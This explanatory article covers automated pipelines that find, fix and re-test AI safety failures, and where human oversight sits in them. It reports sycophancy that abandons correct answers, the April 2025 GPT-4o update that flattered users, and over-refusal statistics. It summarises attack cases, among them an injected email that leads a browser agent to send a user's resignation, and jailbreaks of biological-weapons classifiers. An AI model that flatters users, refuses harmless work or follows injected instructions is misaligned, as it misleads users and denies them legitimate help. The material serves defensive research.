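# Human oversight when finding, fixing and re-testing AI safety failures is automated

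## What is an automated find-and-fix pipeline, and what do people do in it?

An automated find-and-fix pipeline is a repeated cycle in which software searches a language model for unwanted behaviour, changes the model to remove that behaviour, and tests the changed model. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce replies from very large amounts of text. Nobody writes their behaviour line by line, so a developer cannot fix a fault by correcting a line of code. Instead, the developer usually trains the model further. This can leave the fault in place or create a new one, so the developer has to test the model again. For most of the short history of these models, people did this work by hand, and the manual version is easier to understand first.

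### One failure, repaired by hand

A user asks a model what Brendan Canty does for a living, and the model correctly answers that he is a musician. The user doubts this and asks whether the model is sure, but offers no evidence. The model then answers that Canty is a poet. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) use this exchange in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* to illustrate sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with its user at the expense of the truth.

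Models have had this fault since at least 2023. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that models asked "Are you sure?" changed their first answer between 32% of the time (GPT-4) and 86% (Claude 1.3), and more often from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Models in 2026 still differ widely. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested models on questions where half of the user's suggested answers were correct, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the suggestion 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21%.

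Suppose a developer wants to repair the Canty failure. In the traditional routine described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), a person identifies the risk, defines the desired behaviour and builds a dataset for retraining, often several times. Someone first has to notice the failure, either by luck or through red-teaming, which means deliberately testing a system with inputs meant to make it fail. The model being tested and repaired is called the target model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses manual, automated and mixed red-teaming, according to its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024).

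One bad conversation says little about how often the model fails. The developer therefore assembles a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, and picks a judge, the model or rule that decides whether a given response counts as a failure. The result is a failure rate, the share of test inputs on which the target model behaves in the unwanted way. For the Canty failure, Ma and colleagues count only the questions that the model gets right at first:

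failure rate = correct answers abandoned after an objection ÷ correct answers given at first

A model that starts with 200 correct answers and drops 60 of them under pressure has a failure rate of 30%. Ma and colleagues measured four small models, whose average failure rates ranged from 17% to 74%.

The next step is to repair the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples. Here the examples would show the model keeping a correct answer when a user objects. Finally, the developer tests the model again, preferably with a held-out test, which the repairing system never sees or optimises for.

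The re-test often shows that a fix has caused a new problem. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure, its failure rate on a set of fact-checking questions fell by 32.9 percentage points. But the model also became much worse at correcting its own mistakes. When it had started with a wrong answer and then received a reference note containing the evidence, it switched to the right answer 53.7 percentage points less often than before. Shapira and colleagues found the same pattern when comparing models. Opus 5, which was firm with users, also accepted suggestions from sources described as trustworthy only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Safety training against harmful requests has a similar, better-known side effect called over-refusal, in which a model refuses or hedges on harmless requests. In either case, the developer goes back to the training examples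 and starts another round.

### The same work as a loop

An automated pipeline gives most of these jobs to programs. We can divide it into five steps, using the Canty failure as the example.

| Step | What happens | What goes to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A program, often another language model, writes questions and objections that might make the target model give way | Transcripts of the conversations |
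| Judge | A model or rule compares each transcript with a written definition of failure | A label for each transcript, and a failure rate |
| Repair | Software turns the failures into training examples and fine-tunes the target model | A changed model |
| Re-test | The changed model faces held-out tests and a capability gate, a pass-or-fail check that rejects a repair if it damages general ability too much | Scores and a verdict |
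| Release | The developer puts the model into use or sends it back for another round | Conversations with real users, which supply new failures to the search |

In practice the steps overlap. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a loop for a publicly available browser in which a model can read pages and act for the user. The loop targets prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. OpenAI trained a language model to invent these attacks. The attacking model drafts an injection, a simulator runs the browser agent against it and returns a full record of what the agent did, and the attacking model revises its draft. In one case the attacking model planted an email that led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office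 reply. OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent against the strongest attacks, and in December 2025 it reported that it had released one of these versions to all users of the browser.

Sometimes developers use the judge's output directly in the repair. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward during training. On a fixed set of test messages, the main chat model then scored 0.052, against 0.145 for its predecessor GPT-4o (lower is better). In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The measurement on real traffic matters because any such score is a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for the property people care about, and a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimises it (Goodhart's law).

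### The tasks that fall to people

The table leaves out a lot of work that isn't part of any single step. Somebody has to define failure, choose the tests, approve the data or the methods, read the results, decide on release, stop the loop when necessary, and answer for any harm. Programs can help with most of these tasks, and in some pipelines they have taken over part of this work.

Defining failure is harder than it looks in the Canty case. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) put eleven frontier models under pressure and, for six of them, included arithmetic problems with known answers. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to redo the calculation and usually arrived at the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without any visible working, and when the user asserted the opposite answer, it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Counting every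 change of answer as a failure would penalise both models alike. The same difficulty arises in real red-teaming campaigns, after which OpenAI says it has to determine whether the examples break an existing policy or call for a new one. In Google's automated red-teaming, described in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the judges' policies come either from human experts or from guidelines that Gemini writes and people review.

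The choice of tests can determine which model looks safe. Huang and Zhang tested GPT-5-mini and Haiku 4.5 on a set of moral dilemmas. When the user stated the opposite opinion with fair confidence, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than it did without pressure, compared with 13 points for Haiku. When the user merely expressed doubt, the increase was 5 points for GPT-5-mini and 22 for Haiku. A developer who tested only one of these wordings would have sent a different model for repair than a developer who tested only the other.

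People have handed over the approval of data and methods more than any other task. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner built automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and evaluate training methods meant to make a model safer. The agents produced 1,601 methods. A second AI system, rather than a person, read the code for each method and approved it only if it met rules set by the human researchers, including a ban on using test data for training. The human researchers still approved the benchmarks themselves. Before admitting one, they inspected roughly 25 of its test examples, out of an average of about 200, and 25 model responses by hand. This is a meaningful check, but the sample is small for a benchmark whose score would then guide hundreds of experiments.

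An OpenAI release in April 2025 shows how the tasks left to people can go wrong. The company had prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated tests generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy, so there was no measurement of it to compare with the good results. People at the company considered the testers' concerns alongside those results and chose to launch. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. On Monday OpenAI began to restore the older version, which took about a day.

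More automation would not obviously have helped, since the automated evidence pointed towards release. The failure was in how the results were read, and OpenAI wrote that interpreting user feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". Stopping worked reasonably well because staff were watching and could go back to an earlier model. Chen and colleagues instead set a stopping rule in advance, under which each agent ran until it had used up 48 hours or its scores levelled off. Such a rule ends an experiment on schedule, but a model starting to flatter people would not have triggered it.

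### Approving, watching, auditing

People can carry out these tasks in very different roles. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. This covers both someone who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day and someone who reads a log once a week. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a sharper test, asking what happens if the person does nothing.

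A person is a gate if the pipeline can't continue until they act. For example, no fine-tuning run starts until a researcher has approved the data, and no model ships without a signature. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate however routine it has become, so the term describes the person's power to hold up the pipeline, not how well they check the work. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people who confirm one request after another stop paying attention to what they confirm. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this worse.

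Baum and Laux call a person a switch if the process continues without their action but they could have halted or changed it. One example is a researcher who watches training runs on a dashboard and can cancel one. If the researcher is away, a repair that needs approval waits, while one with a ten-minute veto window goes ahead, though the two arrangements may look almost the same on a screen. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes a user who approves consequential actions from one who observes and has activity logs and an emergency off switch.

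The person furthest from the pipeline's operation sets its goals and limits beforehand and audits it afterwards. Baum and Laux treat setting limits and reviewing later as separate modes, but a pipeline that runs unattended for two days will normally need both. Neither can change a decision that has already taken effect, only later ones. The delay may do little harm in a training experiment on an unreleased model, but after a release, users encounter the fault before the auditor does. Delayed review scales, so *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that it will become more common as systems grow more autonomous.

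European law requires something closer to the switch, at least for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page summarises the duty to design these systems so that people can oversee them. The article's text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, includes the ability to override or reverse an output and to halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

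One person may hold several of these positions at once. OpenAI's staff acted as a gate when they decided whether to launch the GPT-4o update, and over the following weekend they monitored it and could intervene. Calling a whole pipeline "human-in-the-loop" or "autonomous" is therefore not very informative without naming the step.

### What "fully automated" usually covers

The same caution applies to claims that a pipeline needs no people. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that designs and refines red-teaming methods "without human intervention", and reports that the system's attacks succeeded every time against GPT-5.1. That phrase accurately describes the search for failures, but the system does not repair GPT-5.1 or decide whether to ship the result. A3 runs from search through to re-test with what its developers call minimal human intervention, but it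 still starts from an example of bad behaviour supplied from outside and works towards limits on failure and lost ability that people chose.

Chen and colleagues' agents had perhaps the most freedom, since they picked their own methods and didn't need a person to approve each training run. But before the agents started, people had selected the ten kinds of failure, checked the benchmarks and written the rules. Chen and colleagues propose that humans choose or build the benchmarks and later refine the methods that the agents find. In the Atlas loop, which led to an actual release, the automated attacker supplied the attacks and OpenAI shipped the update.

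## How do machines find a model's failures, and what do they miss?

People who write test questions by hand work slowly and tend to look for faults they already suspect. Automated red-teaming uses a program to write the questions instead. Ethan Perez and colleagues set out the basic method in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One language model wrote questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, then marked each reply as offensive or acceptable. This found tens of thousands of offensive replies. Perez and colleagues also changed the instructions to the question-writing model and found the chatbot giving out hospital phone numbers as its own and repeating private text from its training data.

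### One round of the search

Most later systems keep the same parts. The model that proposes the inputs is called the generator. The judge's score for each answer goes back to the generator and affects what it proposes next.

In the Canty example, the generator might begin by asking a trivia question and politely doubting the target model's answer. The target model keeps its answer, and the judge gives a score of 0. The generator then flatly contradicts the answer, the target model abandons it, and the judge gives a score of 1. In the next round, the generator writes more flat contradictions, perhaps about other musicians.

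Without the feedback, the generator would only produce a very long list of questions. Perez and colleagues tried versions with and without it. In the simplest, they just asked the model for questions. In the most elaborate, they trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, and used the classifier's output as the reward.

### Why the search needs a reward for variety

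The generator's task can be put in symbols. Suppose it may submit n inputs, x₁ to xₙ. T(x) is the target model's answer to input x, and J(x, T(x)) is the judge's score for that answer, from 0 (safe) to 1 (a clear failure). The generator looks for the set of inputs with the highest value of

average of J(xᵢ, T(xᵢ)) + λ × D(x₁, …, xₙ)

D measures how much the inputs differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common, and λ sets how much weight D gets.

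If λ is zero, the best possible set is n copies of the single highest-scoring input. If the judge scores one objection at 0.9 and a completely different one at 0.6, a generator with two slots averages 0.9 by using the first objection twice and only 0.75 by using each once, so the search never reports the second failure. With λ at 0.2, the repeated objection still scores 0.9, but the mixed pair scores 0.95. A real generator seldom repeats itself word for word, but it writes close paraphrases of whatever worked, which has the same effect.

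Perez and colleagues met this problem when they trained their question generator with reinforcement learning. To discourage it from settling on one successful question, they subtracted a penalty from its reward that grew as it moved away from the ordinary question-writing model it started as. With a weaker penalty, the generator's questions drew offensive replies more often but were more alike.

No setting of λ is right for every purpose. If λ is too high, the generator is rewarded for novel questions that the target model handles well. If D compares wording, it will count a paraphrase as new.

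### Spending a limited budget

Every test takes time and money, so an automated search also needs a way to choose which tests to run. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system built around that choice. Each run has a fixed budget, which was between 1,000 and 3,200 rounds in the experiments. At the start of each round, the software uses its record of earlier results to pick one of 12 risk categories and one of 12 testing strategies. It then tries to retrieve a related case from a store of 4,090, most of them from public benchmarks. A model called the Challenger writes a test from this material, the target model responds, and the judge records whether the target failed and how badly. The software saves all of this to its record for the next round. It does not retrain any of the models during a run, so anything the system learns is in that record.

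CART covers each category once and then mostly chooses by a method called Thompson sampling. For a category r with nᵣ tests and fᵣ failures so far, it draws a random guess at the failure rate:

θᵣ ~ Beta(fᵣ + 1, nᵣ − fᵣ + 1)

The Beta distribution is a curve over the possible rates from 0 to 1. It is wide when there have been few tests and narrows as results come in. The system draws one number from each category's curve and tests the category with the highest number.

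If one category has produced 12 failures in 40 tests, its draws cluster around 30%. A second category with no failures in two tests still has a wide curve, so its draw will be the higher one about one time in three. After 20 tests without a failure, that falls to about one time in 500. This is a sensible way to spend money when failures are frequent. But a fault that shows up in 1% of conversations has about an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 tests, and by then the search will rarely test that category. The formula also counts all failures equally, however serious they are.

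CART uses a rule, rather than a term in an equation, to keep its tests varied. The Challenger receives short descriptions of recent tests and has to change something, such as the subject area, language or format. It also records what it changed so that a reviewer can check. Even so, when Zhang and colleagues tested agents that use tools, one category, malicious tool registration, accounted for most of the tests and most of the failures.

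Static replay, in which software submits the stored cases unchanged, found almost no failures in tool-using agents, while CART found a substantial number in every model. On tests drawn from 760 standard cases of harmful requests, the model GLM-5.2 failed 15 percentage points more often under CART than under replay. These rates depend on where the search looked, so they don't measure how common the failures are in ordinary use.

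Adaptive search also missed risks that replay caught. In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues broke down their risk scores, which have a maximum of 5, by the ability each test exercised. For the proper use of tools, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 all scored zero under CART but between 0.04 and 0.26 under replay. Those scores are low, and the two sets of tests differed in size and difficulty, so the gap may mean little for any one model. It is still a good reason to keep running the fixed tests alongside the search.

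The choice of Challenger, the model that writes the tests, affected the failure rate more than anything else. Zhang and colleagues tested Kimi K2.6 with seven models taking turns as Challenger and as judge. Averaged over the judges, the failure rate was 13% when Gemini wrote the tests and 58% when GPT-5.5 did. A developer who had used only Gemini might have concluded that Kimi was fairly safe, but a low failure rate can simply mean that the Challenger was bad at finding failures.

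### Searching through whole conversations

Auditing agents search for failures that appear only after many turns, or only when a model is given a job that seems to have real consequences. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released one such agent, called Petri, as open-source software in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation to explore in a short, plain-English instruction. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the tools and documents the situation needs, and talks to the target model over many turns. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model scores the finished transcripts on dozens of qualities, such as deception, and the researcher reads the ones with the most worrying scores.

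In a pilot with 111 such instructions and 14 models, Anthropic found that models placed in fictional companies sometimes tried to report wrongdoing that was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Few people would have thought to put that in a fixed test set. People still supplied the instructions and the list of qualities to score, though. Chen and colleagues instead used Petri to check models that their automated researchers had already repaired, and the best repairs still worked in these longer conversations.

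Google describes a larger system in *Gemini 2.5*. Several Gemini models, instructed to act as attackers, talk to the target model in ordinary language without access to its internals. Other Gemini models judge the conversations, and the attackers treat the scores as a reward. People direct the search with policy guidelines, topics in the news and past problems. Google reports that the system produces thousands of useful examples an hour and looks for unhelpful answers as well as dangerous ones. The rate of dangerous-content violations it found fell from about 44% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to about 24% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model resisted this set of attackers better, but a determined search could still get a lot of dangerous content out of a released model.

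OpenAI has used automated attackers beyond the Atlas browser. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that the company used GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection and considered the attacker too effective to release.

A search can also find failures using inputs that no real user would write. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) criticise methods that optimise individual prompts for this, and fixed tests for missing rare failures. Their method searches for categories of ordinary question that lead a model to break its developer's description of how it should behave. These categories are broad enough to turn up in real use, so a developer learns about failures that customers could encounter as well as those that attackers could cause.

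### Anvil and the bounty hunters

Anthropic has compared an automated search for jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) with bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them. The safeguards tested were classifiers that screen conversations for help with biological weapons. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that the automated system had beaten the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. Each comparison paired one of eight bounty questions with one of three generations of classifier. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

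Anthropic published a technical account of the system, which it calls Anvil, in November. The figures for human hours and requests come from a Chinese news report on that account, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). Anvil starts many independent Claude sessions, which test the target model and its classifiers in parallel and adjust their requests based on the responses. Anthropic tried Anvil in three areas.

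| Test | Human testers | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biological-weapons classifiers | In one bounty, more than 7 weeks and 430 hours of work produced a severe jailbreak for 1 of 8 questions and weaker ones for 3 | Ahead in 23 of 24 comparisons and level in 1, within 24 to 48 hours |
| Cyberattack tasks in a simulated setting | Outside experts tried 22 of 24 pairings of task and model and reported success in 11 | Success in all 24, with the first after 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
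| Leaks of the model's hidden reasoning | About 102,200 requests before the first serious leak | 435 requests before the first serious leak |

The news report's headline, that Anvil needed only 1/235 as many requests, comes from the last row and does not concern biology. It compares one first success with another, so a rerun could easily change the figure. A more reliable result from the same test is that Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks after about 102,200 requests, when the experts had only just found their first serious leak. Anvil's worst leaks were about as serious as the experts'.

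The biology result is more persuasive. Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average when both sides had sent the same number of requests, so volume does not explain the difference. However, the 24 comparisons reuse the same eight questions, so they are not separate trials. The setting may also have favoured Anvil. 智东西 reports that, unlike Anthropic's previous automated attacker, Anvil has a tool for probing the classifier's scores, which an outsider would not ordinarily see. On 124 cyberattack tasks with a similar budget, Anvil succeeded at 118 and the older system at 75.

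Human testers still found strategies that Anvil did not. Anthropic sampled attempts by both and had Claude sort them into 54 types of strategy. Both had used 30 of these, only the human testers had used 18, and only Anvil had used 6. The human-only strategies tended to work less well, with a median score of 0.38 against 0.65 for the Anvil-only ones. Because the sorting covered only samples, it may have missed some strategies that either side used. Even so, a company that had replaced its bounty programme with Anvil would have missed about a third of the known strategies.

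Anyone outside Anthropic would find it hard to repeat the exercise. The attacking model's own safeguards, when researchers left them on, blocked up to 97% of the sessions, most of them at the first request. A developer can turn them off for its own tests, but an independent evaluator would need the developer's permission.

Progress also looks smaller when measured with Anvil than with replayed attacks. As Anthropic improved the classifiers that protect hidden reasoning, the share of stored attacks that got past them fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. When Anvil could adapt its attacks, the newer classifiers made them slower and more expensive but did not prevent them. The number of requests Anvil needed before half its sessions succeeded roughly tripled, from 2,631 to 9,003 for the model Opus 5.5.

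### What people supplied to Anvil

Before Anvil sent any requests, Anthropic's staff had made most of the decisions that determine what the result means. They chose the threat model, which is the assumptions about who might attack and what the attacker wants. In the biology tests, the assumed attacker is someone outside the company who wants information about weapons. A search built on that assumption will not discover that the model misleads honest users, however long it runs.

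They also supplied the eight questions, which they had written for the bounty. This is the company's usual practice. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier contest for human testers in which the company set the ten questions and the rule for winning. Researchers could also give Anvil some strategies to start with.

Anvil won 23 comparisons by finding jailbreaks that scored as more severe, so the result depends on how someone chose to define severity. There is no common standard for severity. When Anthropic proposed a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, it wrote that no agreed framework existed and invited criticism. Anvil's lead was large enough that it might well have stayed ahead on a different scale, but the count could have changed.

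The human baseline also depended on what counted as a success. In the cyberattack tests, outside experts reported 11 successes, but Anthropic found that 9 of them had relied on a second model with weaker safeguards or none. Its definition required the protected model to carry out every step itself, which left the experts with 2 successes out of 22. That definition is reasonable for measuring one model's safeguards, but a real attacker could use a second model, and for that threat the experts' 11 may be the more relevant number.

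Finally, Anthropic decided what would count as success. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the company's February 2026 goal, which was to match or exceed the collective ability of all its bounty participants. The test was a report on whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty. Anthropic published the goal more than seven months before declaring it met, which made it harder to change afterwards, but the company also built the system and judged the outcome itself.

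### The judge sets the limit

A failure that the judge scores at zero adds nothing to the generator's objective, so the generator isn't steered toward similar inputs. CART makes this worse because it records the missed failure as a clean test and is then less likely to return to that category. The search therefore moves away from the categories where the judge misses failures.

A judge that checks whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, as in the Canty case, would pass a reply that praises a user's reckless plan, because the model hasn't abandoned a correct answer. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered users in this way, and more tests with that judge would not have exposed the flattery.

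On the CART tests drawn from standard cases of harmful requests, explicit jailbreaks had one of the lowest failure rates of any category, while over-refusal and invented facts had some of the highest. CART found those last two kinds of failure because Zhang and colleagues had put them on the list of risks. A judge with only a rule against harmful help would have passed all those replies. A fault that nobody has listed is even less likely to be found, because the software never selects it for testing.

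Judges also disagree when they score the same replies. Zhang and colleagues had seven models judge Kimi K2.6's replies to a set of stored prompts. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 found no failures, while GLM-5.2 found the most, at 5.5%. With only 76 stored cases, that is a difference of about four replies. Small differences like these can grow when the verdicts guide the search for failures. When GPT-5.5 wrote the tests, Kimi's failure rate was 28% with Claude as the judge and 77% with Gemini. The judges' strictness alone can't explain that gap, because each run's search took its own path. Across all the pairings, the choice of judge by itself explained only about 6% of the variation.

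Using several judges helps with some of this. Six models reviewed 282 cases from one of the runs and largely agreed on which replies were failures, though less on how serious the failures were. This agreement is good evidence against careless mistakes, but much weaker evidence against a fault that all the models overlook. A shared blind spot is probably most likely when the attacker, judge and target model belong to one family, as they do in Google's system.

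Judges also make the opposite mistake. A crude judge may count any reply that lacks the usual refusal wording as a successful attack, even if the reply is useless. StrongREJECT, one of the benchmarks Zhang and colleagues discuss, corrects for this by checking whether the reply gives meaningful help with the harmful request. Without such a correction, a search will fill its report with replies that sound compliant but are useless.

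A person who reads the report will catch many of these false alarms, because they are among the transcripts the judge flagged. Missed failures are among the transcripts the judge passed. There are usually far more of these, and a reviewer has no particular reason to open them. Zhang and colleagues recommend human review or several calibrated judges before anyone draws broad conclusions about safety. Human review can find missed failures only if it includes a sample of the passed transcripts.

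## Can the repair run without people?

A search such as CART or Anvil produces transcripts in which the target model misbehaved. Repairing the model then involves working out what the failures have in common, writing training examples that correct the fault without creating another, and trying several training runs until the settings work. Software can now do most of this too, following a fixed recipe in some systems and choosing the training method itself in others.

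In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues at Meta (2023) paired an attacking model with a target model. In each round, the attacker wrote new prompts modelled on its earlier successes, and the team fine-tuned the target on its own safest and most helpful replies. Four rounds cut the rate of unsafe replies to hostile prompts by up to 84.7%, though people had first curated about 2,400 prompts by hand to train the attacker and test the result.

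### From one bad example to a retrained model

A3, which Zhang and colleagues released as open-source software in March 2026, starts from a single example of bad behaviour. The Canty conversation could serve as that example. A language model describes what went wrong and proposes a hypothesis about what triggered it, perhaps that the target model gives up facts about people when a user expresses doubt. A3 then varies the hypothesis, changing at most two things at a time. The next hypothesis might involve chemistry, and the one after that might involve a user who claims to be a teacher.

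For each hypothesis, an Anthropic tool called Bloom writes 20 queries that should trigger the failure, and A3 makes 20 harmless counterparts by replacing whatever makes the originals harmful. For sycophancy, the counterpart is a conversation in which the model's first answer was wrong and the user is right to object. Without such pairs, the target model could reach a failure rate of zero by never changing its answer. Ma and colleagues found roughly this fault in the Llama model they had trained to resist pressure.

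A3 tries both sets on the target model and logs how often the model fails and how often it is needlessly defensive. A3 uses this log to help choose the next hypotheses. Ten rounds with five or six hypotheses each produce 1,000 to 1,200 queries of each kind.

The software then splits this material into 70% for training, 20% for validation (comparing one training run with the next) and 10% for a final test. The training and validation queries come from the same hypotheses. The final test uses hypotheses that A3 kept apart, such as the most complicated or the least like the rest.

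A second agent does the fine-tuning. It trains a small set of added weights rather than the whole model, and mixes in a lot of ordinary training material so the target model keeps its other skills. After each run it reads the results and changes the settings, including the learning rate, the share of ordinary material and the weight given to each hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues let it do this 30 times. They asked for a failure rate below 5%, a loss of no more than 1% on tests of general ability, and as little needless caution as possible within those limits.

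On A3's own final test for sycophancy, the repaired model, Qwen-2.5-7B, failed 5.3% of the time, narrowly missing the target for failures, and was needlessly defensive 1.1% of the time. On an outside sycophancy benchmark, its failure rate fell from 68% to 42%, while its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell only slightly, from 52.9% to 52.4%. The outside sycophancy result deserves more weight, because the same software generated A3's training queries and its final test. The 26-point drop means the repair carried over to questions from another source, but most developers would not call a model fixed when it still fails on 42% of them.

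Part of A3's advantage seems to come from adjusting its plan as it goes. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a simpler routine that generated ten times as many prompts as needed, kept the tenth that drew the worst replies, and trained the model on corrected versions. Against jailbreaks that combine several tricks in one request, the simpler routine left a failure rate of 19% on the validation queries and 12.7% on the final test, well short of the target.

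A3 did much less for Llama-3.1-8B. With the settings that had worked for Qwen, Llama's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 46% to 12%. To prevent this, the agent gave 85% of the training budget to ordinary material, and the remaining 15% lowered the sycophancy failure rate by only just over two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers of such models should put safety examples into the general training mix instead of adding them to a finished model. A3 can't do this because it starts work after general training ends.

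People had also decided what a repaired model should do. For political questions, they wanted it to present opposing views without taking a side, and to answer plain factual questions without hedging. They picked the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, and designed its instructions to state, for each query, whether the request was unsafe and what kind of response to expect. They also set the two numerical limits. One bad example contains none of this, so a different team could give A3 the same example and get a different model.

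### Repairing the scorer as well as the model

A3 fine-tunes on written examples. Much safety training instead uses reinforcement learning, with rewards from a second model trained on human preferences to score the target model's replies. If this reward model gives a well-written scam email a high score, more training will make the target model better at writing scams.

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for faults in both the target model and the reward model used to train it, and repairs both. An attacking model builds each prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one example, a forensics expert preparing a courtroom demonstration asks for detailed steps to fake a video of someone speaking. The attacking model also writes one harmful and one safe reply to each prompt. The target model answers the prompt and a judge scores its answer, while the reward model scores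 the two prepared replies. These scores show whether the target model would do harm, whether the reward model would reward it, or both. The case where both fail is the most serious, because nothing in the training process would then correct the behaviour.

The order of repair matters, so Liang and colleagues first retrain the reward model to score the safe reply higher in the cases it got wrong, and only then use it to train the target model. When they attacked the repaired system again, the share of attempts that exposed a weakness fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. The first search and the repair together took about 13 hours on eight GPUs.

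Repairing the reward model as well as the target model seems to help, at least for the small target model (1.7 billion parameters) that Liang and colleagues tested. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the target model gave safe replies 86% of the time when they repaired it alone and 95% when they repaired both models. The 95% result used more examples (4,000 against 3,000), but repairing both models with only 2,000 examples still gave 91%.

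People wrote the lists of topics, personas, goals and tactics from which the software builds its attacks, so the fall to 4.3% reflects only how well the repaired model resists attacks of that design. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the system may miss failures in long contexts, and that they did not design it to defend against nonsense strings that work as jailbreaks. It also covers only single exchanges in text, without tools.

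Three security researchers checked the judge, a step that automated searches often omit. They labelled 100 replies from the search, including some that the judge had passed as safe, and agreed with every one of those passes. But if the sample matched the search's success rate, only about 36 of the 100 were passes, and 36 correct passes are consistent with as many as 8% of the judge's passes being wrong.

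Liang and colleagues also argue that the last few failures are not worth removing, because many involve ambiguous requests and a model trained to avoid them all would refuse too much. Their experiments give this some support. When they left out the training examples that discourage over-refusal, the rate of safe replies on the StrongREJECT benchmark rose from 97% to 99%, but wrongful refusals on a separate test rose from 10% to 19%. Somebody has to decide whether a two-point gain in safe replies justifies a nine-point rise in wrongful refusals, because the software has no basis for choosing.

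### Changing the filter instead of the model

Retraining takes hours, and users keep talking to the old model until it finishes. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) instead leaves the target model unchanged and changes the filter around it while the system is running.

A user's prompt first passes through a set of rules, which is empty at the start. If no rule blocks the prompt, the target model writes a reply, and a judge (GPT-4o) checks it before the user sees it. If the judge finds the reply harmful, the system withholds it, and another model, GPT-4 Turbo, writes a rule against similar prompts. This takes about two seconds, and the new rule takes effect immediately. Some rules match patterns of words, such as "teach", "children" and "firearm" close together. Others block any prompt whose meaning, expressed as a list of numbers, is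 close enough to that of the original attack.

Over five trials with 520 harmful prompts each, only 0.27% of the attacks got a harmful reply through to the user, and the system wrote about 240 rules per trial. The judge was mostly responsible for the low rate. Slater says the rate would have stayed low with no rules at all, and that their main benefit is speed, since checking them takes 11 to 15 milliseconds and the judge takes about a second. In a separate experiment, Slater froze the rules after the system had written 159 of them from 260 prompts, then tested them on 260 new prompts from the same collection. The rules alone blocked 178 of these, or 68.5%. The collection consists mostly of blunt requests for harmful help, so the rules might do worse against disguised requests or attacks spread over a conversation.

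Unlike fine-tuning, this kind of repair can't damage a model's other abilities, such as arithmetic, and an operator can undo one rule without affecting the rest. But the model itself is unchanged, so anyone who runs it without the filter gets the original harmful behaviour. The rules also blocked about 4% of harmless requests in the main trials. An attacker might provoke the system into writing very broad rules that block legitimate users, a risk that Slater raises but did not test.

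People chose the judge and gave it "zero tolerance" instructions. While the system runs, they can review any rule on a dashboard and switch it off. Rules take effect before this review, so the operator is what Baum and Laux call a "switch", who can turn a rule off, and not a "gate", who must approve it first.

### Agents that choose the method

The automated alignment researchers of August 2026 had much more freedom than any of these systems. Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They have since narrowed the title to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* and changed their description of the repairs from "preserving" general ability to "largely preserving" it. The main figures are the same.

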